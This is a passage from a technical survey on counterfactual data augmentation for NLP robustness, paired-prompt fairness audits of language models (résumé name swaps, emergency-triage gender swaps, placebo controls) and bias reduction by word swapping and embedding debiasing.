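Sentiment models also improved on text from other sources. BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews after training on 3,400 original and edited film reviews, compared with 80.0% after training on 3,400 originals. It also gained about four points on Twitter posts and Yelp reviews. The natural language inference models were tested only on pairs from SNLI or from the same editing process as the training data.

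### The same amount of ordinary data

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on the same 8,300 originals and edits and tested it on MNLI, an inference dataset that draws on ten other sources of text. Its median accuracy was no better than after training on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy, but adding ordinary pairs improved it just as much.

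The edited data were also less varied, with about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that editing an example takes people about as long as writing a new one. If so, they see no obvious reason to collect edits for training.

The two kinds of data gave similar results on most of the challenge sets tested. The exception was a set that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation but leaves the correct label unchanged. On that set, the model trained with edits did worse than one trained on the 1,700 originals alone.

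### When editors leave a relevant feature alone

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation. Suppose the person editing the job applications always changes the licence and never the degree. Each degree then appears equally often under both labels, just as each name does. The model learns to ignore degrees as well as names, because nothing in the data distinguishes a relevant feature that nobody edited from a spurious one.

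Joshi and He work this out in a linear model. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has robust features $x_r$, whose relation to the label is stable, and spurious features $x_s$, whose relation to it can change in new data:

$$x_r=y\mu_r+\text{noise},\qquad x_s=y\mu_s+\text{noise}$$

The noise has variance 1 in every coordinate, and the vectors $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$, which describe how the features depend on the label, both have length 1. The model predicts $y$ with a weighted sum of the features, using the weights that minimise the squared error. On unedited data, these are

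$$\hat w=\left[\tfrac13\mu_r,\ \tfrac13\mu_s\right]$$

so the model relies on the spurious features as much as on the robust ones. A complete edit moves $x_r$ by $-2y\mu_r$, which takes it to where the other class normally lies, and leaves $x_s$ alone. Every value of $x_s$ then occurs with both labels, and the best weights become $[\tfrac12\mu_r,\ 0]$. This is the ideal classifier, which uses all the robust features and none of the spurious ones.

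Now divide the robust features into an edited group, with mean vector $\mu_{r1}$, and an unedited group. Let $a=\|\mu_{r1}\|^2$ be the edited group's share of the robust signal, so the unedited group's share is $1-a$. If people edit only the first group, the best weights are

$$\hat w_{\text{inc}}=\left[\tfrac{1}{1+a}\mu_{r1},\ 0,\ 0\right]$$

To compare the models, Joshi and He use test data in which the spurious features are unrelated to the label, and compute the average squared difference between each model's output and the ideal classifier's. Without edits, this error is 1/6. With incomplete edits, it is

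$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

Incomplete edits therefore do more harm than good when $a$ is below one half. Joshi and He put the threshold at 0.767, but one term in their proof wrongly treats the edited and unedited features as uncorrelated, although both depend on the label.

For example, let each group be a single feature and let $a=0.25$, so the means are 0.5 for the edited feature, 0.87 for the unedited one and 1 for the spurious one. Accuracy here is the share of test examples for which the output has the right sign:

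| Model | Edited weight | Unedited weight | Spurious weight | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 84% |
| Trained without edits | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 76% |
| Trained with incomplete edits | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 69% |

The incomplete edits removed both the spurious feature and the more informative of the two robust features. With $a=0.6$, they still reduce the error to 0.125 and raise accuracy to 78%, although a threshold of 0.767 would predict harm.

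The threshold also depends on the strength of the spurious features. If $\|\mu_s\|^2=s$, the same calculation gives a threshold of $1/(1+s)$. With $s=0.25$, editors would have to cover 80% of the robust signal before their edits helped, because weak spurious features do little damage. If the spurious features are as strong as the robust ones and reverse direction in the new data, the model trained without edits drops to 50% accuracy, and even very incomplete edits help.

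Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, compare the classifiers' directions instead of their errors. Their formula also gives one half when the spurious and robust features are equally strong. They suggest that sentiment depends on fewer features than inference does, so edits cover a larger share of them. This would explain why edited film reviews helped with Amazon reviews while edited SNLI pairs didn't help with MNLI.

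Their examples suggest that sentence structure is one of the neglected features. One review calls a film predictable, "but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". A model trained on original reviews classified it as positive with 99% probability, while a model trained with edits leaned slightly negative. Minimal edits mostly replace words, so they provide little training signal about how "but" changes the meaning of a sentence.

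Edits that keep the label can be incomplete too. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) imagine a model that should judge how helpful a product review is, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. An editor assumes that a review with a positive tone came from someone who liked the product, and writes a negative version. But if the reviewer was being sarcastic, the editor should have written a neutral version, because sarcastic reviewers in this example use a neutral tone when they like a product. Without that version, the model may still respond to the difference between positive and neutral tones. Mouli and colleagues recommend giving editors every likely reading of a text.

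### From one kind of edit to another

To test their explanation on real data, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Lexical edits replace a few words without changing their part of speech ("swimming" becomes "running"), insertions only add words, and phrase edits replace a short phrase. Each training set had 700 originals and 700 edits, and the baseline had the same number of unedited examples. The columns give the accuracy on each type of edit:

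| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Phrase | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Lexical edits | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase edits | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

The model trained on insertions did well on other insertions but scored 67.8% on lexical edits and 55.0% on negation edits, compared with 75.2% and 69.3% for the baseline. The negation test had only 80 examples, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Phrase edits transferred best, probably because replacing a phrase can change almost anything.

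The harm mostly disappeared when edits made up a tenth of 7,000 training examples. The model trained with insertions then did about as well as the baseline on both lexical and negation edits. This fits the linear model. If a tenth of the examples are edits, an unedited feature points to the right label in nine tenths of the data and to the wrong one in the rest, so it keeps 80% of its original covariance with the label. But spurious features also keep 80% of theirs, so using fewer edits loses much of the benefit of editing.

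Training on one type of edit does not always hurt performance on others. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on one type raised accuracy on another above the baseline in 10 of 12 comparisons.

Joshi and He kept the number of SNLI examples at 1,400 and added one type of edit at a time. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they added types, and with all the types included it was higher than with unedited data. Collecting more edits didn't help as much, apparently because workers kept making the same kinds of change. Beyond about 2,000 examples, unedited data did better than edited data.

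The benefit also depended on the model. With the full set of edits, BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI, against 59.7% with the same amount of ordinary data. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with the edits and 73.8% with ordinary data. It may already have learned to use the features that the edits highlight.

### New clues in the edits

Edits can also strengthen the correlations they are meant to break. In SNLI, a hypothesis with "no" or "not" is usually a contradiction, and Joshi and He found that such hypotheses were contradictions even more often in the edited data. Adding "not" is an easy way to turn an entailment into a contradiction. If many workers do this, the word becomes a systematic off-target difference.

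The effect showed up in the trained models. On the test that adds "and false is not true", models trained with edits had 49.6% accuracy, compared with 57.5% for models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. On MNLI pairs whose hypotheses contain a negation but aren't contradictions, the accuracies were 55.7% with edits and 63.3% with ordinary data.

When more than 90% of a hypothesis's words occur in the premise, the label is usually entailment, and this was true even more often in the edited data. It's not clear whether this made the models worse. On a challenge set where high overlap is misleading, both models were right less than 10% of the time, which leaves little room for a further drop.

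### Looser edits

If minimal edits vary too little, the editor could change more. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) extracts the main topics of a film review, such as "movie" and "plot devices". A GPT-2 model trained on text with the opposite sentiment then writes a new sentence that contains those words. In one version, the new sentence also keeps the longest neutral opening of the original.

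Howard and colleagues added 2,203 such sentences to 8,173 original ones and trained RoBERTa on them. The additions raised accuracy from 90.4% to 91.9% on Amazon reviews and from 77.9% to 78.7% on Twitter posts. With the better of two automatic methods for minimal edits, accuracy was 91.0% and 77.6%. Minimal edits by people did as well as the looser ones on Amazon reviews and better on Twitter, at 80.3%. Howard and colleagues did not compare the looser edits with an equal number of new ordinary reviews, so they haven't answered Huang and colleagues' objection.

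The looser edits may also have done better because more of their labels were right. One reviewer complained, "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast", but went on to praise the game. An automatic minimal edit changed "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately", which made a positive review more positive, although its new label was negative. In the looser version, the reviewer ends by refusing to recommend the game. Even so, when Howard and colleagues checked 50 of their sentences that kept a neutral opening, only about half had changed sentiment.

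When Howard and colleagues dropped the requirement to reuse the original review's topics, accuracy fell on every test except ordinary film reviews from the original source. Among the looser edits, those closer to their originals did slightly better on Amazon reviews and Twitter posts. The best degree of similarity seems to lie between a minimal edit and an unrelated review.

### Extra constraints in training

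Fan and colleagues keep the minimal edits and add two penalties to the training loss. The first treats the originals and the edits as two separate environments and penalises the model unless the same classifier works best in both. This is meant to recover relevant features that are visible in the originals but hidden by the edits. The second applies to the part of each text's representation that doesn't affect the prediction, and pushes that part to be the same for both members of a pair. It therefore uses the pairing explicitly, which ordinary training does not.

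The penalties raised average accuracy on data from other sources by 1.0 to 5.9 points. With human edits, RoBERTa improved from 91.6% to 93.0% on sentiment and from 71.0% to 72.7% on inference. The largest gain, from 81.6% to 87.5%, came with automatic edits of film reviews. But RoBERTa had scored 90.3% after training on the original reviews alone, so the penalties reversed only part of the drop the automatic edits had caused.

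*SALAD* (2025) also uses the pairing directly, through contrastive training that pushes the representation of each text away from that of its edited version. A language model writes the edits.

### Edits by language models

Language models can produce far more edits than crowd workers, and it should be easier to make them vary the type of edit. The main difficulty is ensuring that the correct label has changed. In *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), five models edited texts and 90 people labelled samples of the results. For sentences from film reviews, people judged that between 42% and 73% of the edits had changed the sentiment, depending on the model and method. Using another language model as the judge didn't solve the problem, because even the best judges' estimates of the success rate differed from people's by an average of 22.78 percentage points. Judges whose labels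 were closer to people's led to better results in training.

*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) has the editor try again, with feedback, until a classifier's prediction changes. When Llama-3.3-70B edited inference hypotheses, this raised the success rate from 53% for a single direct request to 68%, and training on the resulting edits improved accuracy. But stopping when the prediction changes is risky for training data, because if the classifier relies on a spurious feature, an edit can change that feature and the prediction without changing the correct label. Training on that edit with a new label would reinforce the reliance on the spurious feature.

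Wrong labels may be one reason for the mixed results in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, which trained a multilingual version of BERT on inference examples in six languages. Adding edits by the language models Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 raised its accuracy in English from 72.2% to between 73.5% and 74.6%, but lowered it in Swahili from 59.0% to between 55.2% and 57.7%. On a second task, sorting sentences by topic, the edits often changed a classifier's prediction without changing the correct topic. These three language models are well behind current ones, so newer models may make fewer such errors.

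Filtering edits before training on them can help. *COFFEQA* (2026) describes an earlier system, DISCO, in which a language model writes inference edits and a second model, trained for the task, filters them before a smaller model learns from them. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) validates edits that reverse the sentiment towards one aspect of a product or service. Training on the validated edits raised accuracy on edited test pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%, compared with 68.7% for edits from prompting alone and 64.1% for swapping words from a list. Word swapping also slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary examples. These gains, like the results of Kaushik and colleagues' inference tests, are on edited pairs, where training on edits has an obvious advantage.

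## Paired prompts as tests for unequal treatment

Fairness tests give a model two prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. The design comes from studies of employers, and it shares many of the problems that social scientists encountered in those studies.

### Matched job applications

In early experiments on hiring, researchers sent pairs of actors, one White and one from a minority, to real interviews. They matched the actors on height, age and dress and trained them to behave alike, but two people always differ in other ways, and the actors knew what the study was about. Written applications avoid both problems. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered over 1,300 job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. Applicants with White-sounding names needed to send about 10 résumés to get one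 interview invitation, while those with Black-sounding names needed to send about 15. A White-sounding name brought as many additional invitations as eight more years of experience.

The researchers usually answered each advertisement with four different résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave a Black-sounding name to one résumé of each strength. No employer received a minimal pair, presumably because sending the same résumé twice would have revealed the experiment. Over thousands of applications, the other differences between résumés averaged out. A language model that reads each application in a separate conversation can't notice the repetition, so a researcher can send it the same text twice and change only the name.

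### What a name signals

Random assignment shows that the name made the difference, but not what employers inferred from it. "Lakisha" may suggest a poorer background as well as a race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this with Massachusetts birth records. Among mothers who gave their daughters one of the study's White names, 91.7% had finished high school, compared with 61.0% for the Black names. Among mothers of all White and Black girls born in the state, the figures were 83.9% and 70.2%. The gap in mothers' education was therefore about 31 points for the study's names, more than double the gap of about 14 points for all girls.

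Within each race and gender, names with less-educated mothers did no worse than other names, which is evidence against class as the explanation for the result. Résumés with the name Latonya, which had the least-educated mothers of all the names, drew invitations 9.1% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for Aisha, which had the best-educated mothers among the Black women's names. But each group had only nine names, and each man's name appeared on only about 70 résumés, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect of class.

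*How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) shows why it is hard to choose names that signal race but not class. In a survey of 7,881 people, respondents recognised Black names typical of the least-educated mothers as Black 91.8% of the time, but those typical of the best-educated mothers only 59.5% of the time. About 92% of children named DaQuan and of those named Jabari have Black mothers, but 13% of DaQuans' mothers have some college education, compared with 57% of Jabaris'. A researcher who wants a clear signal of race will therefore tend to pick names that may also signal class, while middle-class names signal race less clearly. Gaddis didn't ask what class people read into the names, so the link between names and class comes from birth records.

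Names also suggest an age. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names given to children born between 1974 and 1979, and Gaddis found that over a third of later studies reused names from their list or another published one. In a prompt written in 2026, such a name suggests someone of about fifty, which fits badly with a recent graduation date. If only one name in a pair is dated, age becomes an off-target difference. It helps to use many names from the same birth years in each group, and researchers can also prompt the model for the race, class and age it associates with each name.

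### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned the idea behind these tests into a formal definition. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Let $A$ be the protected attribute, $X$ the other things known about the person, and $\hat Y$ the model's prediction. Let $U$ stand for background factors that $A$ does not influence and that nobody observes directly. Write $\hat Y_{z}$ for the prediction the model would make if the attribute had the value $z$ and $U$ were the same. For a person with attribute $a$ and other features $x$, the prediction is *counterfactually fair* if, for every outcome $y$ and every other value $a'$ of the attribute,

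$$\Pr\bigl[\hat Y_{a}=y\,\big|\,x,a\bigr]=\Pr\bigl[\hat Y_{a'}=y\,\big|\,x,a\bigr]$$

To compute the right-hand side, we infer what we can about this person's $U$ from the data, set the attribute to $a'$, and recompute everything the attribute influences. Swapping a word in a prompt changes the attribute without recomputing what it influences.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one group also like red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. To put numbers on it, let $A$ be 1 for members of that group and 0 for others, let $U$ be aggressiveness, and let the liking for red cars be $X=A+U$. A driver with $A=1$ and $U=2$ then has $X=3$. Here is how two pricing formulas treat this driver:

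| Predicted risk | Actual driver | Only $A$ changes | $A$ changes and $X$ follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| $X-A$ | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The first formula ignores the group, so it passes a word-swap test. It is still unfair by the causal definition, because the driver pays more for a taste that comes from the group rather than from aggressive driving. The second formula corrects for that taste, which makes it counterfactually fair, but it fails the word-swap test.

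The same thing can happen with real data. Kusner and colleagues used a survey of 21,790 law students to predict their first-year grades. One predictor used only earlier grades and entrance-exam scores, so changing a student's recorded race could not change its predictions. But the predictions did change when they simulated each student with another race and let race influence the earlier grades and scores.

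A name swap on a résumé therefore tests whether the model responds to the name when the work history stays the same, but not whether someone of another gender or race would have had that history. The fuller definition requires a causal model, and Kusner and colleagues concede that many different causal models fit the same data equally well. The swap is much easier to carry out because it needs no causal model.

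### Swapping gender in emergency triage

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, cite Kusner and colleagues' definition but run the narrower test. They turned records from a Boston emergency department into short descriptions giving each patient's age, gender, complaint, vital signs and medications. They also added a first name typical of the patient's gender and race, since the records contain no names. In 9,346 pairs, the second description changed the gender and the name ("Keisha, 59-year-old female" became "DeShawn, 59-year-old male") and kept everything else the same. Five models assigned each description an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

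Young and Matthews report the share of pairs in which the two versions got different levels. They also report a ratio: the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level, divided by the number in which the man did. With $f$ for the share and $r$ for the ratio, the net difference is

$$f\,\frac{r-1}{r+1}$$

The net difference is the percentage of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level minus the percentage in which the man did. Random variation adds about equally to both percentages, so it raises $f$ and moves $r$ towards 1 but has much less effect on the net difference.

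| Model | Pairs with different levels | Ratio | Net difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 |

DeepSeek and Gemini treated women as less urgent more often than men. For GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral, the ratio of these two frequencies could be 1. Nemotron's ratio is close to 1, but its net difference is as large as Gemini's, in the opposite direction. The ratio was also misleading when Young and Matthews told DeepSeek to reason step by step. It fell from 2.15 to 1.35, but many more answers changed with gender, so the net difference roughly doubled, to 8.6 points.

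Young and Matthews's effects amount to net differences of 1.7 and 4.4 points. Guerra-Adames and colleagues found an effect of similar size in records from Bordeaux, where patients described as female got a less urgent score about 2.1% more often. Young and Matthews describe their own effects as much larger, but they are comparing a ratio with a difference in frequency.

The gap was widest for chest pain. DeepSeek gave the less urgent level to the woman in 91 of these pairs and to the man in 10. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.83. Gemini's overall ratio rose with age, from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those 65 and over. Hospital studies of heart attacks found the reverse, with the largest excess in deaths among younger women, so Gemini does not seem to be simply copying a known human pattern.

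These results don't show which level was right. Young and Matthews excluded 22 records with complaints tied to one sex, such as pregnancy, and assumed that changing the patient's sex left the correct level unchanged in every other pair. But there could be medical reasons to rate a man and a woman with the same chest pain differently. They therefore call their figures disagreement rates, not estimates of harm.

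### Placebo swaps

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender, because each gave different levels in more than 5% of pairs, the limit they had set for random variation. Their own data suggest that this limit was too low. In one condition, intended to reduce bias, they removed the name, age and gender from both descriptions. This made the two texts in each pair identical, so any difference in the answers had to be random. Gemini gave different levels in 0.5% of these identical pairs and GPT-4.1-Nano in 4.8%, well below their rates for swapped pairs. The rates for DeepSeek (11.9%), Mistral (13.5%) and Nemotron (63.5%) were about the same as with the swap or higher. Removing those details could itself make a model less consistent, but for these three models the number of changed answers is poor evidence of sensitivity to gender.

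A *placebo swap* provides another check. It changes the text in a similar way to the real swap but leaves the attribute alone, as a sugar pill imitates a drug without the active ingredient. Young and Matthews changed only the patient's name to another of the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" to "Aaliyah". Answers that change after this swap reflect randomness or a response to the particular name, but not a response to gender. These are the results for DeepSeek:

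| What changed | Pairs with different levels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and name | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name only, same gender and race | 9.9% | 1.02 |
| Nothing (identical texts) | 11.9% | 1.00 |

The placebo changed almost as many answers as the real swap, so most of the 12.0% has little to do with gender. However, the direction of the changes shows that DeepSeek does respond to gender. The full swap favoured men by more than two to one, while the identical texts had a ratio of exactly 1.00. The ratio for the name change means less, because both versions of the patient have the same gender.

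Changing only the gender had a weaker effect than changing both the name and the gender, possibly because it produces patients such as "Keisha, 59-year-old male", whose name suggests a different gender from the one stated. Changing fewer words does not necessarily make a test cleaner if the resulting text is unlikely.

Gemini's results show that a placebo has to run under the same conditions as the real swap. Changing both the name and the gender altered 11.7% of its answers, but changing only the gender altered 19.2%, and changing only the name altered 18.5%. Young and Matthews ran the separate conditions through a different hosting service from the one that produced the original answers. Every condition on the new service changed 18% to 19% of the answers, so the service itself probably caused many of the changes. This weakens their suggestion that a matching name stabilises the model's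 answers, and that its bias against women arises only from the combination of name and gender.

### Random variation in free text

Triage levels are easy to compare, but most answers from language models are free text, and two answers to the same prompt are rarely identical. *FAIRPAIR* (Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick, 2024) measures bias relative to this variation. A model repeatedly continues a sentence about John, who works as a doctor, and then does the same for Jane. GPT-3.5 then rewrites John's continuations so that they are about Jane. Without this step, the scoring tool could rate the two sets differently just because one is about John and the other about Jane. In one example, a standard toxicity classifier rated a sentence about a "black man" as 14% more likely to be toxic than the same sentence about a "white man".

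They then compare the two sets of texts by sentiment or by vocabulary. Let $B$ be the average difference between a text from one set and a text from the other, and let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the average differences between texts within each set. The score is

$$F=\frac{B^2}{V_1V_2}$$

If John and Jane get the same treatment, texts from different sets should differ about as much as texts from the same set, and $F$ should be about 1. If texts within each set differ by 0.2 on average and texts from different sets by 0.3, then $F$ is 0.09/0.04, or 2.25.

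Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues tested models from GPT-2 to InstructGPT, all now several generations old. The differences between the sets exceeded random variation in every model except GPT-2. Continuations about John more often mentioned finance and technology, while those about Jane more often mentioned family, hobbies and kindness. The larger models had smaller absolute differences but higher scores, because their answers also varied less.

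One weakness is that only John's texts go through the rewriter. In one of them, GPT-3.5 changed "you forget something" to "you don't forget something". If such changes are systematic, they increase the difference between the sets much more than the differences within them, so $F$ could rise above 1 without any bias. Filters remove the worst cases. A placebo with two men's names in place of John and Jane would help here too, since $F$ should then stay close to 1.

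The score also does not measure direction. Suppose we apply it to the triage levels, counting a pair as 1 if the levels differ and 0 if they match. If $B$ is DeepSeek's 12.0%, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ are both its 11.9% for identical texts, the score is about 1.02. That suggests almost no bias, although the changes favour men by two to one. A small but consistent shift hardly alters how often two noisy answers differ, so the signed average is the better measure where answers have a natural order.

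### Can race change while all else stays fixed?

A deeper objection is that the comparison may not make sense. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann has argued that counterfactual models of this kind are the wrong way to detect discrimination, in both law and social science. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, develop the objection for algorithms. They consider the claim "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." To judge whether it is true, one must know what Nora would be like if she weren't Latina, and that depends on what race is.

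Kasirzadeh and Smart distinguish three views of race. If race is a biological trait, one can imagine changing it alone, but they reject this view as scientifically outdated. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social category created by history and unequal power, then where Nora grew up and how people have treated her may be part of being Latina, so one can't remove the category and keep the rest of her life as it was. They add that no neutral standard determines which facts about Nora to hold fixed, and different choices can reverse the verdict.

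Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, and they say that an experiment with randomised names changes one aspect of race, which is how others perceive it. Bertrand and Mullainathan also note that, strictly speaking, they measured the effect of how a name sounds. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people do not agree on how they perceive race either, so the same problem arises for perception.

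The defence seems stronger than that reply allows when the test is of a language model. The model receives text, so a researcher can replace "female" with "male" and leave the other words unchanged. The claim that DeepSeek would have treated the same description as urgent more often if it had contained "male" instead of "female" requires no theory of gender, and it matters to patients whatever gender turns out to be.

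But the objection still affects how researchers interpret the result. Suppose a model rates DaQuan's application lower than Jake's and Jabari's about the same as Jake's. If race and class are separate, comparing DaQuan with Jake confounds them, and the researcher should look for names that differ only in race. But if a lower social position is part of what race has come to mean in the United States, removing it from the comparison removes some of the discrimination the test was supposed to find. Whether class is an off-target difference or part of the intended contrast therefore depends on what race is, a question researchers face whichever names they choose.

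### Short prompts and full documents

Even a clean result may apply only to the kind of prompt tested. Young and Matthews point out that a triage nurse also sees how a patient looks, breathes and walks, none of which is in their descriptions. They call their results a lower bound on the bias in real encounters, but this doesn't follow, because the extra information could either strengthen or weaken the influence of gender.

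Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier test set for sentences that people would rarely write, such as "I'm a mustachioed guy". A short template contains few details besides the name and gender, so these may affect the result more than they would in a long document. They may also make the purpose of the test obvious. In a full résumé they make up less of the text, but swapping the name leaves other signals, such as colleges and clubs, unchanged.

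Adding realistic details to the prompts can reverse a test's conclusion. Karvonen and Marks found that telling models not to discriminate seemed to work in simple hiring prompts, but stopped working once the prompts included details such as a company's description of its culture. The models then favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, a bias that an audit using only the simple prompts would have missed.

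## Reducing bias with pairs

The pairs that reveal unequal treatment can also help to reduce it. The simplest method is group-term swapping. A program copies each training example and swaps any words on a list of pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother", but keeps the label. The model then trains on both versions. A language model learns to predict the text itself, so it doesn't need a label. With swapping, each occupation appears equally often after "He works as" and "She works as" in its training data.

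Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, did this while training a small model to imitate GPT-2. They had the small model continue sentences about professions, such as "A flight nurse is a registered", and classified each continuation as male, female or neutral by its most strongly gendered word. For each group of professions, they divided the smaller of the male and female counts by the larger, so 1 means equal numbers. The average was 0.49 without swapping and 0.75 with it. It reached 0.90 when they also changed the probabilities that the small model imitated. For each possible next word, they used the higher of GPT-2's probabilities after the original text and after the swapped text.

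Matzken, Eger and Habernal (2023), in *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling*, got mixed results from training GPT-2 on swapped books. One test compares sentences such as "This man is a carpenter" and "This woman is a carpenter". After training on the swapped books, the model preferred the male version 55.1% of the time, compared with 59.1% after training on the same books without swapping. It preferred stereotypes to their opposites about as often (66.2% compared with 66.5%), and its score on a test of associations in its activations got slightly worse. The training changed only a small number of added parameters, which may have limited the effect.

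### Names, grammar and facts

A program that swaps pronouns but not names will call Tom "she". One early version avoided this by leaving a pronoun alone if it referred to a named person. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) point out in *It's All in the Name* that the copy of a sentence about a named man is then identical to the original, so it adds another sentence linking "he" with words like "executive". Suppose 80 of 100 sentences about executives use "he", 20 use "she", and three quarters of each group name the person. Combining the originals with the copies lowers the share that use "he" to 72.5%, whereas swapping every pronoun would lower it to 50%.

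Their solution is to swap names as well, using fixed pairs drawn from the 2,500 most common names of each gender in US records. They pair names that are similarly common and signal gender about equally strongly. If a common male name were replaced with a rare female name, the female name would appear mostly in contexts taken from men, and the model could learn to associate it with those contexts. Another approach hides names during training, but *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) notes that real texts still contain names, so the correlations remain when the model is in use.

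Grammar complicates swapping gendered words because English pronouns don't match one to one. "Her" corresponds to "him" in "I gave her the report" and to "his" in "her manager approved it". Demir and colleagues use a program that chooses between "him" and "his" based on the neighbouring words. Other languages need more changes. In Russian, for example, a past-tense verb must agree with the gender of its subject.

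Some words have no counterpart, or have several. For race, Gupta and colleagues had to map each group's words to those of three other groups. Demir and colleagues swap only "black" and "white", and leave fixed phrases such as "Black Friday" and "white wine" alone. Their program also changes the gender of people it wasn't meant to, turning "His advice to his son" into "Her advice to her daughter".

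Swapping genders can make a sentence false or ambiguous even if it stays grammatical. *Counter-GAP* (2023), a set of paired tests for how models interpret pronouns, excludes swaps that give historical people the opposite gender, change the right answer, or leave it undetermined. For example, "he" in "Maria told Tom that he had won" is Tom, but "she" in "Maria told Anna that she had won" could be either woman. When Gupta and colleagues checked 500 of their gender swaps by hand, 22 were wrong.

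Even correct swaps can produce text that people would rarely write, and training on it can make a model worse at language. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by having Llama-3-8B-Instruct rewrite each swapped sentence with more context. It then discards the 30% of sentences whose meaning is most uncertain to the model to be trained, measured by sampling several rephrasings and checking how much their meanings vary.

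They tested the results on StereoSet, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotype to its opposite (ideally 50%) and how often it prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one (ideally 100%). A third score combines the two:

| Model | Training | Prefers stereotype | Prefers meaningful | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 60.0% | 79.9% | 64.0 |
| BERT | Plain swapping | 58.6% | 68.4% | 56.7 |
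| BERT | Swapping with context | 57.8% | 78.7% | 66.5 |
| GPT-2 | None | 63.2% | 77.5% | 57.0 |
| GPT-2 | Plain swapping | 57.3% | 69.6% | 59.4 |
| GPT-2 | Swapping with context | 56.1% | 75.3% | 66.0 |

The added context mainly protects the model's language ability. It reduces the preference for stereotypes by only about one point more than plain swapping does. The rewritten sentence and the original are also no longer a minimal pair, so Llama could add stereotypes about the new gender along with the context.

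### Removing a gender direction

An older method uses pairs of single words. Word embeddings, which were common before today's language models, represent each word as one fixed vector. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, derived a gender direction $g$, of length 1, from pairs such as "she" and "he". They then removed it from the vector $w$ of every word that should be neutral:

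$$w'=w-(w\cdot g)\,g$$

Bolukbasi et al. (2016) adjusted the embeddings of pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that the two words differed only in gender, which made both equally close to "babysit". They reported that their debiasing method greatly reduced gender bias while keeping the embeddings useful.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argue in *Lipstick on a Pig* that methods like this one mostly hide the bias. The distances between the supposedly neutral words still reflected gender, and the gender associations could be recovered from them.

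A small example shows how this can happen. Let the first coordinate be the gender direction, and let the second reflect the other words that a word tends to appear with:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (0.6, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |
| Receptionist | (0.5, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| Engineer | (−0.6, −0.7) | (0, −0.7) |
| Programmer | (−0.5, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) |

None of the words now has a gender component, but "nurse" is still 0.1 from "receptionist" and 1.4 from "engineer". Anyone who knows that people associate "nurse" with women could guess from these distances that they associate "receptionist" with women too.

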